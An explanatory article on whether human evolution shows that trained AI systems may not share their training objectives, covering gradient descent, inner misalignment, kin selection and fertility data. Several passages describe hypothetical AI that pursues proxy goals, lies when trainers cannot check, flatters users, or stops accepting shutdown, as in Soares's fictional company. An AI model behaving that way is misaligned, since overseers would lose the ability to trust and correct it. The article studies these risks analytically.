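# Human evolution as evidence about whether AI systems will share the goals they are trained for

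## Natural selection, learning in the brain and AI training

Natural selection shaped humans by favouring those who passed on their genes, yet few people treat this as the aim of their lives. Since 2007, writers on AI safety (the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm) have used this fact as evidence about machines. They argue that developers also shape an AI system through a long process of correction towards a measured target, so the system may likewise end up with a goal other than that target. Critics accept the facts about humans but think the argument compares AI training with the wrong process. They say an AI in training is more like a child learning from reward and experience than a species evolving over a million years.

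Following the dispute takes some knowledge of how engineers train a neural network, how selection changes a species, and how a single brain learns.

### Training a neural network

A neural network is a large mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026), a set of university lecture notes, uses the example of telling cats from dogs. A colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels amounts to 30,000 numbers, three for each pixel, and the network has to turn these into a single number, 0 for a dog or 1 for a cat. Its answer depends on its weights, which are adjustable numbers that determine how strongly each input or intermediate result counts. Large modern networks have many billions of weights. Engineers start with random values and use an automatic procedure to improve them.

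The procedure needs a score. A loss function measures how far the network's answers lie from the right ones on a collection of examples, the training data, and a lower loss is better. One common choice is half the squared difference between the right answer and the network's answer, added up over the examples. Gradient descent then trains the network by repeatedly nudging every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Hanada compares it to finding the lowest point of a dark landscape with a ball: let the ball roll a little, stop it, let it roll a little more. Position in the landscape stands for the weights and height stands for the loss. If $J$ is the loss and $\theta_i$ is one of the weights, each step makes the change

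$$\theta_i \;\to\; \theta_i - \epsilon \, \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_i}$$

The fraction is the slope, or how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. The small number $\epsilon$, the learning rate, sets the length of the step.

Suppose a toy network has a single weight, which multiplies its input. The input is 2, the correct output is 6, and the weight starts at 1. The network outputs 2, an error of 4, so the loss is ½ × 4² = 8. The slope of the loss with respect to the weight is −8, so a learning rate of 0.1 raises the weight by 0.8, to 1.8. The output rises to 3.6 and the loss falls to 2.88. A real training run adjusts all the weights at once in this way, over many steps, usually with a small random batch of examples at each step.

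Many tasks have no single right answer to measure against. In reinforcement learning, the system acts, in a game or a conversation, and a reward function scores how well it did. Training then adjusts the weights to make highly rewarded actions more likely. Chatbot developers generally use both methods. They first train a network to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, then adjust it with rewards, some of which come from human ratings. The term "training objective" covers both the loss and the reward that a training process uses to score a system.

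The training objective affects the network only through these corrections. Once training stops, the network computes its answers from its weights alone, and nothing guarantees that the weights contain a copy of the objective. They contain whatever lowered the loss on the training examples, including accidental patterns. Hanada imagines a set of photographs in which several Siberian huskies stand in snow. Gradient descent may settle on the pattern "snow means dog", which scores well on those pictures. Engineers hold back some data to test for such failures, and a photograph of a cat in snow would expose this one. But if the test pictures come from the same collection, they may well show the same huskies in the same snow.

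That cat's situation is a small example of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions that shaped a system and those it later acts in.

### Outer and inner misalignment

Distribution shift can make a system mislabel inputs, and it can also reveal that a system has learned the wrong goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), the source of much of this debate's vocabulary, describes a hypothetical system trained to navigate mazes and rewarded whenever it reaches a door. Every door in training is red, so a system that seeks doors earns exactly the same reward as one that seeks red things. The reward therefore can't favour either goal, and any preference must come from something else, such as which goal the network learns more easily. If the doors are then painted blue and red objects are placed in the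 maze, the system that seeks doors still reaches them, while the one that seeks red things navigates just as skilfully to a red object.

A trained system can fail to do what its designers want in two ways, and a school can illustrate both. The first is *outer misalignment*, in which the training objective itself differs from what the designers want. Suppose a school wants its pupils to understand history but marks them on how many dates they can recite. A pupil who cares only about marks will memorise lists of dates.

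Suppose, though, that one girl at the school gets top marks, and that years of marking have left her wanting to please her teachers. Nobody can tell in the classroom, because good marks please teachers. Then she goes to a university where examiners mark anonymous scripts and no lecturer knows her name, and she stops studying. This is *inner misalignment*, in which the trained system pursues goals that differ from its training objective. A better history test would have fixed the outer problem but not the inner one.

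The word "goal" means more for some machines than for others. In the most demanding sense, it applies to a *mesa-optimizer*, a trained system that has a goal of its own and searches through possible actions or plans for those that do well by that internally represented standard. "Mesa" is the opposite of "meta", and a mesa-optimizer is one level below gradient descent, the optimizer that produced it. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, a bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle but does not search for anything, because its designer did all the searching. A chess program that compares thousands of possible continuations before choosing a move does search. Whether a particular neural network does anything similar depends on its inner workings, and watching its behaviour may not settle the question. A network can also go badly wrong without searching, as the one that mistook snow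 for a dog did.

### Natural selection and inclusive genetic fitness

Evolution by natural selection requires no designer. The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced it to three principles, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* sets out. Individuals vary; some of the variation is heritable, so offspring on average resemble their parents more than they resemble other members of the species; and different variants leave different numbers of offspring. Darwin illustrated this with a population of wolves. Wolves with longer legs run faster, catch more prey, starve less often and raise more young, and the young inherit the long legs. After enough generations long legs are the norm, and this doesn't require any wolf to want long legs or a large family.

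Counting only an animal's own young leaves much of nature unexplained. A worker honey bee has no offspring and spends her life gathering food for her mother's larvae. Rubin (2024), in *Inclusive Fitness and Kin Selection*, traces the standard explanation of such cases to the biologist William Hamilton, who published it in 1964. A gene spreads if it leaves more copies than competing genes, no matter whose bodies carry them. Since relatives share genes, a gene that disposes its carrier to help relatives can spread even if helping leaves the carrier worse off.

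*Inclusive genetic fitness*, usually shortened to "fitness", takes this into account. It measures an organism's success in passing on its genes, both through its own offspring and through help to relatives. Rubin explains that one counts the offspring that an organism causes, which may differ from the offspring that it has. The total excludes offspring that it owes to a neighbour's help and includes offspring that it makes possible for a relative, weighted by its relatedness to that relative, $r$.

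For a full sibling $r$ is 0.5, and lecture notes from Texas Tech University show how to calculate this. Suppose an animal carries a rare gene. The chance that the gene came from its mother is one half, and the chance that she also passed it to a given sibling is one half, so the chance that the sibling shares it through the mother is a quarter. The chance through the father is also a quarter, which brings the total to one half.

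Hamilton's rule then states when selection favours a costly act of help:

$$rB > C$$

Here $C$ is the cost to the helper and $B$ the benefit to the relative, both in numbers of offspring. For example, a bird that could raise four chicks might raise only three because she spends part of the season feeding her sister's brood, so $C = 1$. If her help lets her sister raise three more chicks than she otherwise would have, $B = 3$. Then $rB$ = 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than 1, so a gene for such help will tend to spread. Her inclusive fitness is 3 chicks of her own plus 1.5 from the help, or 4.5, compared with 4 if she had not helped. If the sister had gained only one chick, $rB$ would have been 0.5 and selection would have acted against helping.

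The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane is supposed to have joked that he would lay down his life for "two brothers or eight cousins". That is the break-even point, since the relatedness of first cousins is one eighth. A person without children can therefore still pass on some of their genes indirectly, as an aunt does when her help allows more of her nieces and nephews to survive and have families.

### From genome to adult values

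Selection changes which genomes are common in a population. It cannot directly adjust an opinion or a desire in a living brain. A genome guides the growth of a brain, and the brain then learns for itself.

Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, offers one account of how the two fit together, which Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes for general readers. Byrnes divides the brain into a part that learns and a part that steers the learning. The learning part includes the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum. At birth it produces little that is useful, somewhat like a neural network with random weights, but it gradually acquires a model of the world, skills and plans through experience. The steering part is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. It is mostly hardwired, and its signals guide what the rest of the brain learns. Here, *reward circuitry*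 means the largely inborn brain systems that mark experiences as good or bad and so steer lifetime learning. *Lifetime learning* means the changes that experience makes in one brain between birth and death.

Reward circuitry responds to things that happen long before an animal reproduces. Food and warmth feel good, and so do play, exploration and company, which build skills that are useful years later. A reward for reproduction itself would come too late to teach a young animal anything, and an animal can't learn from its own death. The reward signals differ between species even where the learning machinery is much alike. A squirrel may be fascinated by acorns, while a human infant attends to faces and voices and grows up to be good at conversation.

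How literally to take this division is an open question. Asterisk calls the theory far from validated in its details but cites some evidence that fits it. Fei Chen and colleagues found in 2023 that a disproportionate share of the distinct cell types in the mouse brain are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. That is roughly where we would expect the extra variety if evolution put most of its species-specific instructions into the steering part. The broad picture of inborn reward and learned content is enough for the argument about AI, and it doesn't depend on every detail of Byrnes's anatomy being right.

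Natural selection shapes what a person cares about indirectly, in three steps. Over generations, selection changes genomes. A genome builds a brain with a learning system and reward circuitry. Over a few decades, that brain's experience produces an adult with values, who may be devoted to her children, to chess or to a church her grandparents had never heard of. This is a *two-level optimization*, in which an outer process adjusts a learning system that then does its own learning.

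Natural selection changes a species much more slowly than learning changes an individual animal. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, illustrates this with a single generation of an animal species. The animals learn throughout their lives, and between them perform many billions of steps of learning. When they die, what they learned is lost, although people save part of it by teaching their young. Differences in reproductive success then make one small adjustment to the genome, slightly shifting the balance of traits in the next generation, and the cycle repeats.

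### The two comparisons

In ordinary AI training, gradient descent directly adjusts the weights of the network that will later act. In the human case, either natural selection or learning in the brain might correspond to this process, and the dispute is about which comparison to use.

In the *evolution comparison*, natural selection corresponds to AI training, and human values correspond to the AI's goals. In the *development comparison*, a person's lifetime learning corresponds to AI training, and the brain's reward circuitry corresponds to the reward function.

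| In AI training | Evolution comparison | Development comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Natural selection | Lifetime learning |
| Training objective | Inclusive genetic fitness | Signals from the reward circuitry |
| Weights | Genomes | Connections in one brain |
| The AI's goals | Human values | One adult's values |

Both columns describe the same human beings, but they suggest different forecasts about AI. In the evolution column, the objective was fitness, and the result was a species that cares about friendship, music and good food and rarely thinks about how common its genes are. Someone who reasons from that case will expect an AI's goals to be loosely related to its training objective, in ways that are hard to predict.

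The link between training and values looks more predictable in a person's development than in evolution. *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, an essay about artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the breadth of human abilities), observes that people's values have much in common with the experiences they have found rewarding. Someone who grew up loving dogs probably does not want a future without dogs. The match is imperfect, since people do not simply maximise the activity of their reward circuitry, but an observer could have predicted the connection from the person's upbringing.

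Which comparison is better affects what a developer can expect. Suppose a company rewards its system for honest answers throughout training. If the evolution comparison is right, the company can infer little from those rewards about whether the system will care about honesty once its circumstances change. If the development comparison is better, the company can reasonably expect some regard for honesty, though perhaps with oddities where the rewards were patchy.

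## The argument from evolution and how strong a claim it makes

The argument began as an observation in evolutionary psychology, the study of how natural selection shaped the human mind. Writers on AI risk later based forecasts on it, ranging from the weak claim that a training process can fail to pass on its objective to the strong claim that it nearly always will. An objection that refutes the strong claim may not refute the weak one.

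### From taste buds to neural networks

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made this observation in his 2007 essay *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*. His main example is the taste bud. Fifty thousand years ago, sugar and fat were scarce, and people who liked them ate better and left more children. People still like them in countries where calories are plentiful and overeating does harm. Taste buds are connected to reward circuitry and make people want more of whatever they have just eaten. That includes ice cream, which has more sugar, fat and salt than anything their ancestors could find. Yudkowsky notes that someone deliberately trying to spread her genes would never eat a cookie unless she was starving.

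He compares the taste bud with a screwdriver. The designer of a Phillips screwdriver had cross-headed screws in mind, but the tool itself does not contain that intention, and it will not change shape when someone holds it against a slotted screw. The taste bud had no designer. It came from a long line of ancestors who liked sugar and had children. The essay cites a 1992 chapter by the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides.

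Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter*, also from 2007, asks why humans didn't evolve to want only to spread their genes. He thinks such an animal is possible in principle. It would need no separate hunger, because it would know that starving animals have no young. But it would have to understand how eating in autumn leads to offspring the next summer, and for millions of years no brain could do that. Natural selection instead favoured simpler rewards for behaviour that correlated with reproduction, such as eating, building nests or helping siblings. When human ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get more of the same rewards. Yudkowsky calls the result "a thousand shards of desire", and he is glad of it, since these desires include love of music and of one's children. Each desire is for a *proxy*, something that a creature or an AI system pursues for its own sake and that correlated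 with fitness, or with a training objective, under past conditions.

Neither essay mentions AI. Twelve years later Hubinger and colleagues applied the observation to machine learning, comparing evolution to gradient descent and treating the human brain as a mesa-optimizer. A plant, they point out, only carries out responses that selection favoured, while a human brain searches for ways to reach its goals. The brain can therefore produce behaviour that no ancestor ever showed, such as building a computer or deciding not to have children. This gave a reason to expect trouble under distribution shift, because new behaviour serves the brain's own goals and can do very badly by the standard of fitness.

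Hubinger and colleagues put little weight on the comparison with human evolution. In a footnote, they describe it as "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)" and warn that it would not survive intense scrutiny. They also wanted to replace the earlier term "optimization daemons", which came out of discussions about humans and evolution, partly because it made machines sound human. They base their own case for worrying about AI on other arguments, such as the one about the maze with red doors.

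Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made a much bolder claim in 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, his numbered list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He argues in item 16 that even very hard training on an exact loss function does not create a copy of that function inside the AI that the AI keeps pursuing when conditions change. He says this is what happened in "the only case we know about", human evolution, and that there are "deep theoretical reasons" to expect it again, because the first solutions that a search process finds will score well without having the score as their goal.

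In item 21 of the list, Yudkowsky adds that training constrains a system's beliefs more than its goals. Suppose a delivery robot wrongly believes that a bridge is open. It drives to the river, the parcel arrives late, and training corrects the belief. Now suppose the robot knows all the roads but wants its dispatcher's approval and doesn't care about parcels as such. As long as prompt deliveries earn approval, it makes no mistakes for training to correct. Learning about the world pushes every system towards the same facts, but a system can have any goals that fit its training. Yudkowsky concludes that capabilities carry over to new conditions better than alignment, meaning having the goals the designers intended.

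In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares, also of MIRI, uses this difference to predict when alignment will fail. He expects a *sharp left turn*, a jump in AI capability across many domains at which alignment fails to carry over. He describes a fictional company that trains an AI in video games. The AI learns to let certain characters switch it off, to leave the landscape of *Minecraft* intact, and to answer moral dilemmas correctly. Then it becomes able to do science and engineering far beyond anything in its training. Its habits of accurate thinking carry over because many different tasks taught the same lessons, much as counting apples and counting coins teach the same arithmetic. No comparable set of shared lessons taught it what to want, so it stops being willing to be switched off.

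Soares calls human fitness "the central analogy" for this prediction. He adds that understanding what selection had favoured did not make humans want it, a point the 2007 essays had only touched on. Apes ate because they were hungry, and they could not have reasoned their way to eating for the sake of their genes. Humans can now reason that way and still eat because they are hungry. They invented condoms, and they would fight anyone who tried to take away their enjoyment of good food and told them to calculate the genetic benefit of each meal.

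In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares brought the argument to general readers in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The central claim of its fourth chapter, *You Don't Get What You Train For*, is that there is no "reliable, direct relationship" between what a process trains for, what the resulting creature wants, and what it ends up preferring most, as quoted in SuperSummary's guide to the book. The example is again food. Selection favoured people who ate calorie-rich food, and those people had a taste for sugar, fat and salt. Yet according to SuperSummary's account, their descendants would rather have ice cream than honeyed and salted bear fat, which has more calories, and some deliberately eat sucralose, a sweetener with no calories.

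Sucralose is a weak example. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* points out that selection favoured reproduction, and favoured calories only as a means to it. Where food is plentiful, overeating damages health and fertility, so a sweetener without calories brings people closer to what selection favoured. The reviewer also doubts that anybody is failing to have children because they crave sweetener. This seems right, but most of the chapter's point still holds, because sucralose does show that people can satisfy a taste without getting the calories it used to track. Showing that people can depart from fitness itself takes an example like contraception, which Soares had used in 2022.

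AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* mentions the peacock's tail as a trait that would have been hard to predict from the rules of selection. The tail makes it harder for the bird to survive but attracts mates, so it too shows that selection has surprising results, but not that those results depart from fitness.

*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page of the book's online supplement, uses squirrels to explain how such drives arise. According to the page, squirrels with a slight instinct to hide nuts survived more winters, and their descendants hoard compulsively. A squirrel can do this without knowing that winter is coming. Hiding nuts as part of a plan to have young in spring would require a far more sophisticated brain, and the squirrel's ancestors had to get through the winter without one. Such instincts are crude. In several studies, squirrels left upwards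 of 70 percent of their hidden nuts unrecovered, and beavers plug holes when they hear running water but ignore leaks that experimenters have made silent.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that gradient descent works similarly, by strengthening whatever mechanism most easily brings an immediate improvement in behaviour. They suggest that chatbots may have acquired something like an urge to flatter because training often rewarded flattery. They argue that an AI could also learn the wrong goal without any instincts, because its training data may fit "do what helps the user" and "do what makes the user say it helped" equally well. They call squirrel-like drives "just one possible example" of what could go wrong, and they expect trouble from any method of growing a superintelligence, including those with no parallel in biology.

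### The premises

Put together, these works give an argument with four premises.

1. Natural selection shaped human brains by favouring whatever raised inclusive genetic fitness under ancestral conditions.
2. Humans nevertheless do not have fitness as their aim. They pursue proxies for it, and they go on doing so under new conditions in which this lowers their fitness.
3. AI training resembles natural selection in the respects that led to this. It reinforces behaviour that scores well, and it does not write the training objective into the system as a goal.
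4. Powerful AI systems will act under conditions very different from those of their training.

The conclusion is that a powerful AI system will probably pursue something other than its training objective, and that the difference may appear only after conditions change.

The conclusion concerns inner misalignment, so it would apply even to a company that had found a perfect training objective.

The second premise is a factual claim about people. The development comparison challenges the third. The fourth matters because a mismatch can be harmless for a long time. Soares said in an interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking that enjoying sweet and fatty food led people to eat healthily in ancestral conditions, but that the small difference between what people enjoyed and what was good for them became a big one when they invented Oreos and Doritos. An AI system might cause such a change itself,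 since developers want it to produce new technology.

The premises describe only one case, so they do not justify the word "probably" in the conclusion. The argument needs another premise, either that the human outcome is typical or that some independent reason makes the same outcome likely in machines.

Predicting catastrophe from this conclusion requires a further claim. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares complains that people conflate two claims. The first, which he hopes is uncontroversial, is that humans regularly trade fitness off against other things they value. A commenter agrees and adds that evolutionary psychologists have thought so for about 35 years. The second, which Soares believes but admits is more debatable, is that the future would not be particularly good if an AI cared about goodness only in the way that humans care about fitness.

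One reply is that people love their children, which is fairly close to caring about fitness, and that an AI with a comparable regard for human welfare might be good enough. Soares answers that most parents would still love a child who somehow exchanged her genes for silicon. Loving one's children ordinarily serves genetic fitness but can fail to in extreme cases, and he expects a powerful AI to push the world towards extreme cases. Someone could accept all four premises and their conclusion but reject this last step, for example because they expect no single AI to have that much power.

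### Three readings

On its weakest reading, the human case is an *existence proof* that selecting for something can produce a mind that does not want it. A single case is enough to establish this. It counts against the assumption that hard training on a simple objective guarantees a system with that objective as its goal. In practice, this means only that a developer who has rewarded honesty needs some further evidence that the system values honesty.

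Hubinger and colleagues are right to say "to some extent," because humans prove the point for natural selection, but the proof applies to gradient descent only as far as the third premise holds.

On the second reading, which is *statistical*, selecting for something usually produces a mind that does not want it. Yudkowsky comes closest to resting this claim on the human case. In *AGI Ruin* he objects in advance to other evidence about how learning systems behave, because none of it comes from an outer process that produced a general intelligence. Humans are the only example of a general intelligence produced that way. Restricting the evidence like this makes the human case more relevant, but it also reduces the sample to one. A second example that had adopted its objective would lower the observed failure rate from 100% to 50%.

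*Are humans misaligned with evolution?* restates the argument with the conclusion that alignment "doesn't happen by default". This could mean that alignment isn't guaranteed, which the existence proof supports, or that alignment usually fails without special effort, which requires much more evidence. Much of the disagreement about the evolution argument comes from one side defending the first claim while the other attacks the second.

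On the third reading, the human case is an *illustration*. It shows a mechanism at work, but the reason to believe in that mechanism comes from a separate argument, usually that training can only reward behaviour and that many different goals lead to the same behaviour in training. The evolutionary example helps a reader see the possibility, as a drawing helps a reader follow a geometry proof that doesn't depend on it. Hubinger and colleagues mainly use the example this way and make no statistical claim from it.

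Yudkowsky's item 16 combines the statistical reading with the illustration in a single sentence, appealing to both the one known case and theoretical reasons. Soares also does both. He uses an argument about learning in general to explain why capabilities carry over and goals do not, then calls humans the "one real example of intelligence being developed" when he defends the idea that capability may jump suddenly. His case depends on this example more than it might seem to, because his theory makes few predictions that anyone could check on present systems. He says in advance that an AI giving good answers to moral questions would be little evidence against him. He notes that chimpanzees follow human cues better than squirrels do, but that this hardly means an enhanced chimpanzee would be more willing than an enhanced squirrel to give up its hunger.

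By 2025 the two had become more careful about the comparison, though no less confident that AI would go wrong. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another page of the book's supplement, they recommend using biological analogies narrowly and with care. They doubt that evolution, rerun from something like a jellyfish, would produce human values again. They also think that gradient descent would produce different values from natural selection even in a perfect copy of the ancestral environment. On this view, the human case shows only that a trained mind's goals can be hard to foresee, not which goals an AI will have. Their confidence that AI will go wrong therefore has to come from their general argument about training.

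Objections affect the three readings differently. If critics show that gradient descent differs from natural selection in a way that matters, the statistical claim loses its only data point. The existence proof still holds for evolution but is weaker evidence about machines. The argument that evolution was meant to illustrate is hardly affected, because it is about gradient descent, and experiments on neural networks can test it.

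A commenter on Soares's essay points out a limit on all three: since evolution failed, any successful method of aligning AI will have to exploit some difference between AI training and human evolution. Developers therefore can't use the human example to judge which methods are promising unless someone also works out which differences matter. Soares himself grants that people have a better chance than natural selection had, because they can foresee the problem and adjust their training. The commenter also asks whether raising a child should count as a "real example of intelligence being developed". If so, there are billions of human examples, and in many of them the child ends up caring about what her parents encouraged.

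### What the human case adds

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, has asked whether the human case adds anything to the abstract point that many goals fit the same training behaviour. If humans had turned out to care only about preserving their genes, he reasoned, then by analogy gradient descent would tend to produce AI systems that care only about preserving their weights. That would be alarming, because such systems would have a motive to resist correction. Yet in the argument from evolution, the opposite finding, that humans care about other things, is the cause for alarm. Garfinkel was not sure he endorsed his own reasoning, which felt a little sophistic to him.

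The puzzle depends on thinking of selection as if it aimed at a particular goal. Selection and gradient descent both act on behaviour in the situations that occur. In the ancestral environment, a creature that wanted to maximise its fitness might have behaved much like one that wanted to fill the universe with its DNA, or one that wanted as much sex as possible with fertile partners. In that case, selection could not have favoured one over the others, and which one emerged would depend on other things, such as which goal was simplest for a brain to contain.

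The same reasoning works for AI without any mention of humans, as the maze with red doors showed. Trainers who reward truthful answers to questions they can check might get a truthful system, or one that lies whenever they can't check. Someone who already accepts this learns little from the fact that humans don't pursue fitness, because they would already expect something like it.

The human case is more useful against optimists who agree that many goals fit the training but expect the system to settle on the simplest, which they assume will be the one its designers had in mind. Fitness is a simple standard, and selection applied it for hundreds of millions of years, yet animals ended up with a mix of separate drives. Soares's point about condoms also has some force against the idea that a mind will adopt its training objective once it is clever enough to understand it, a possibility the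 abstract argument leaves open. Humans came to understand natural selection, and very few of them adopted its standard as their own.

Garfinkel suggests looking in more detail at how human values turned out, beyond the fact that people care about things other than their genes. He takes killing as an example. People who committed random acts of violence often died for it or became outcasts, and most people today find it very hard to kill. This looks like a success for selection, and developers who reward non-violent behaviour would welcome a similar result. But the aversion is not strong enough to prevent all murder, and a small minority of people hardly have it. It also weakens when the method is unfamiliar, so people find it easier to kill with a drone strike than with a rock.

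Some of these failures may have occurred because killing sometimes benefited the killer. On high-end estimates, there was about one killing for every four of our ancestors. Garfinkel gives the human record a B-minus as a precedent for training AI systems not to kill, and calls it medium-reassuring. Others would grade it lower because AI systems will not face the situations that early humans faced. Researchers also know far more about a language model's training data than about daily life in the Stone Age, so such questions may be easier to answer by studying the models directly.

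### How far one case can shift a belief

The statistical reading treats the human outcome as evidence, and a calculation with invented numbers shows how strong that evidence might be. Suppose that someone is undecided, and gives a probability of 50% to the hypothesis that trained minds usually miss their objective. If the hypothesis is true, it was no surprise that humans missed fitness, so let the probability of that outcome be 0.99. The calculation also needs the probability, $q$, that humans would have missed fitness even if the hypothesis is false and trained minds usually do adopt their objective. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the new probability of the hypothesis is

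$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.99}{0.5 \times 0.99 + 0.5 \times q}$$

If $q$ is 0.95, the result is 0.495 divided by 0.970, or 51%, so the human case shifts the person's belief by one percentage point. If $q$ is 0.30, the result is 0.495 divided by 0.645, or 77%.

The argument's force therefore depends on whether evolution could have produced a creature devoted to its genes. Someone who thinks it never had a real chance, because no ancestral brain could form the idea of a gene, would choose a high value of $q$. Similarly, if a girl fails a history exam written in a language she has never learned, her result is almost no evidence of how well her school teaches history. Someone who thinks selection could have produced such a creature, but didn't, would choose a lower value.

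*Thou Art Godshatter* supports both views. It says that such a creature is possible in principle, which suggests a lower $q$. But it also says that evolution was too slow and clumsy to rebuild the brain around a single goal once humans could reason, and that another billion years of selection might have done it, which suggests a higher $q$. The human case is weak evidence about AI if humans missed fitness because of handicaps that only evolution has, and better evidence if the cause is something that gradient descent shares, such as strengthening whatever works first. The squirrel is close to the extreme case of weak evidence. It cannot represent its fitness, so its love of nuts would be unsurprising whether or not trained minds usually adopt their objectives.

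The result also depends on the starting probability. A sceptic who initially gives the hypothesis a 10% probability and accepts the low value of 0.30 for $q$ should raise that probability to 27%. That is a large change, but she would still think that trained minds usually adopt their objective.

The existence proof doesn't depend on any of these estimates. Anyone who claims that training *always* instils its objective has to give the human outcome a probability of zero, so this one case refutes the claim, however confident they were in it.

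Both results assume that natural selection is a fair example of training. If it isn't, the hypothesis about trained minds predicts nothing about humans, and the undecided person should stay at 50%. Both results also assume that humans did not end up pursuing what selection favored, which is passing on their genes. Some critics deny this, pointing to noble families who schemed for centuries to continue their bloodlines, and to how far humans now outnumber every other ape.

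## Do people pursue genetic fitness?

The argument from evolution is that people do not *want* fitness, but most of the available data are counts of children. These counts are imperfect evidence of what people want, because a man may father six children by accident and a couple who long for a large family may have none.

### What a person devoted to fitness would do

A man who wanted above all to spread his genes would find sperm donation very attractive. It takes a few hours, and other people raise and support the children. In 2023 a Dutch court barred a man from donating again after he had fathered at least 550 children. Yet most men never consider donating, and clinics in several countries struggle to find donors.

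Practical obstacles partly explain why more men don't donate sperm. Clinics turn many applicants away, many countries limit how many families one donor can help, and if every man volunteered there would be far too few recipients. These obstacles would not deter a man who cared only about his genetic fitness. A commenter on Shoshannah Tekofsky's *Deprecated: Some humans are fitness maximizers* imagines that such a man would donate under a dozen false identities and break into laboratories to swap the samples, starting the day he first heard this was possible. The nearest real cases are the fertility doctors who secretly used their own sperm on patients. Another commenter points out that even these doctors do not seem to have spent any money on having more children, although they could have paid for a dozen surrogate mothers.

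Contraception is more familiar evidence. The United Nations estimated that 874 million women of reproductive age used a modern method in 2021. Selection gave people a desire for sex, and contraception lets them satisfy it without having babies. But people had ways to avoid raising children long before modern contraception. Jacob Cannell's 2023 essay *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* dates the first condom-like devices to at least 5,000 years ago, and some hunter-gatherers limited their families by infanticide. A desire for sex was never enough to produce grandchildren, because a newborn dies if nobody looks after it. People also needed a desire to keep babies alive, and most still have one.

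However, infanticide is a poor substitute for contraception, because the mother has already gone through a pregnancy, which takes a great deal of energy and can be fatal. Cheap and reliable contraception therefore did change people's circumstances. It lets them act on a preference for fewer children with little effort or risk, and very many do. In a 2022 survey of adults in Michigan by Jennifer Watling Neal and Zachary Neal, about 22% neither had children nor wanted any.

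People eat ice cream because it tastes good, without considering how it will affect their number of descendants. This is good evidence about what people want, but eating ice cream probably has little effect on how many children they have. Obesity can make it harder to conceive, but heart disease mostly strikes after people have had their children. Tekofsky proposes a more revealing test, a pill that would make the healthiest foods taste the best. She expects most people would take at least one. A commenter who was trying to lose weight agreed, but only for the sake of a longer and more pleasant life, and had not considered that better health would allow more children. Someone devoted to genetic fitness would also take the pill, so taking it doesn't by itself show which goal a person has.

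Birth rates also need careful interpretation. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* put the world average at 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.3 in 1990. More than half of all countries were below 2.1, roughly the level needed for a population to replace itself. South Korea's rate was 0.72 in 2023. If that continued, each generation would be about a third the size of the one before.

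The world's average number of births per woman is not low by prehistoric standards if we count only the children who grow up. Women in the distant past had many more births, but roughly half of all children died before adulthood. Since the human population barely grew over most of its history, the average woman must have raised only about two children who went on to have families. People today could raise many more than that. In the first half of the twentieth century, the Hutterites, a religious farming community in North America, averaged about ten births per woman, and most of the children survived. With modern food and medicine, many other couples could do the same, but hardly any try.

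### Wealth and family size

If people used their resources to leave more descendants, we would expect the rich to have the largest families, as they once did. *Survival of the Richest* (Clark and Hamilton, 2006) found in English wills from 1585 to 1638 that the richest testators left about twice as many children as the poorest.

In *Social Versus Reproductive Success* (1986), Daniel Vining argued that this relationship had reversed. He reviewed data on family size in modern populations and found that people with more wealth, education or measured ability generally had fewer children. The main exceptions were people who had children while birth rates were rising in the mid-twentieth century. Vining called the reversal the central theoretical problem of human sociobiology, the study of human social behaviour as a product of natural selection.

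In *Sex, Status, and Reproductive Success in the Contemporary United States*, Rosemary Hopcroft (2006) found that men with high incomes had more biological children than men with low incomes, while women with high incomes had fewer than women with low incomes. So Vining's reversal does not hold for every measure of success, or equally for both sexes.

Small families may also be consistent with pursuing fitness, because having fewer children can leave a couple with more grandchildren. Suppose one couple has four children, who each have two children, so the couple has eight grandchildren. Another couple has only two children but gives them a better education and more money. If that helps each of them raise five children, the second couple has ten grandchildren.

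Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson tested this idea in *Low Fertility Increases Descendant Socioeconomic Position but Reduces Long-Term Fitness in a Modern Post-Industrial Society* (2012). They followed the descendants of 14,000 people born in Sweden between 1915 and 1929, across four generations. People from smaller families did better socially and economically, and so did their descendants. The advantage was greatest in families that were already well off. But these descendants did not have more children to make up for the smaller families they came from. In general, people who had more children also had more descendants in later generations.

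The Swedish parents behaved as if they were trying to raise successful children. Having small families helped them do that, but it did not leave them with more descendants. These four generations lived in a peaceful welfare state, and wealth might matter most in a famine or a war. But the advantage in such rare disasters would have to be large to make up for a loss in every ordinary generation. It seems more likely that wealth and status were good proxies for fitness in Clark and Hamilton's England, and that people still pursue them although they are no longer good proxies.

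### Is anyone a fitness maximizer?

None of this shows that people are indifferent to having descendants. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares makes the modest claim that people trade fitness off against other things, which is compatible with their caring about descendants. He separates this from two other claims. One is a more pessimistic claim about an AI that cares about goodness only in the way people care about fitness. The other is that AI systems will not by default leave humanity a good share of the universe out of a spirit of cooperation. Facts about human families can establish only the first claim.

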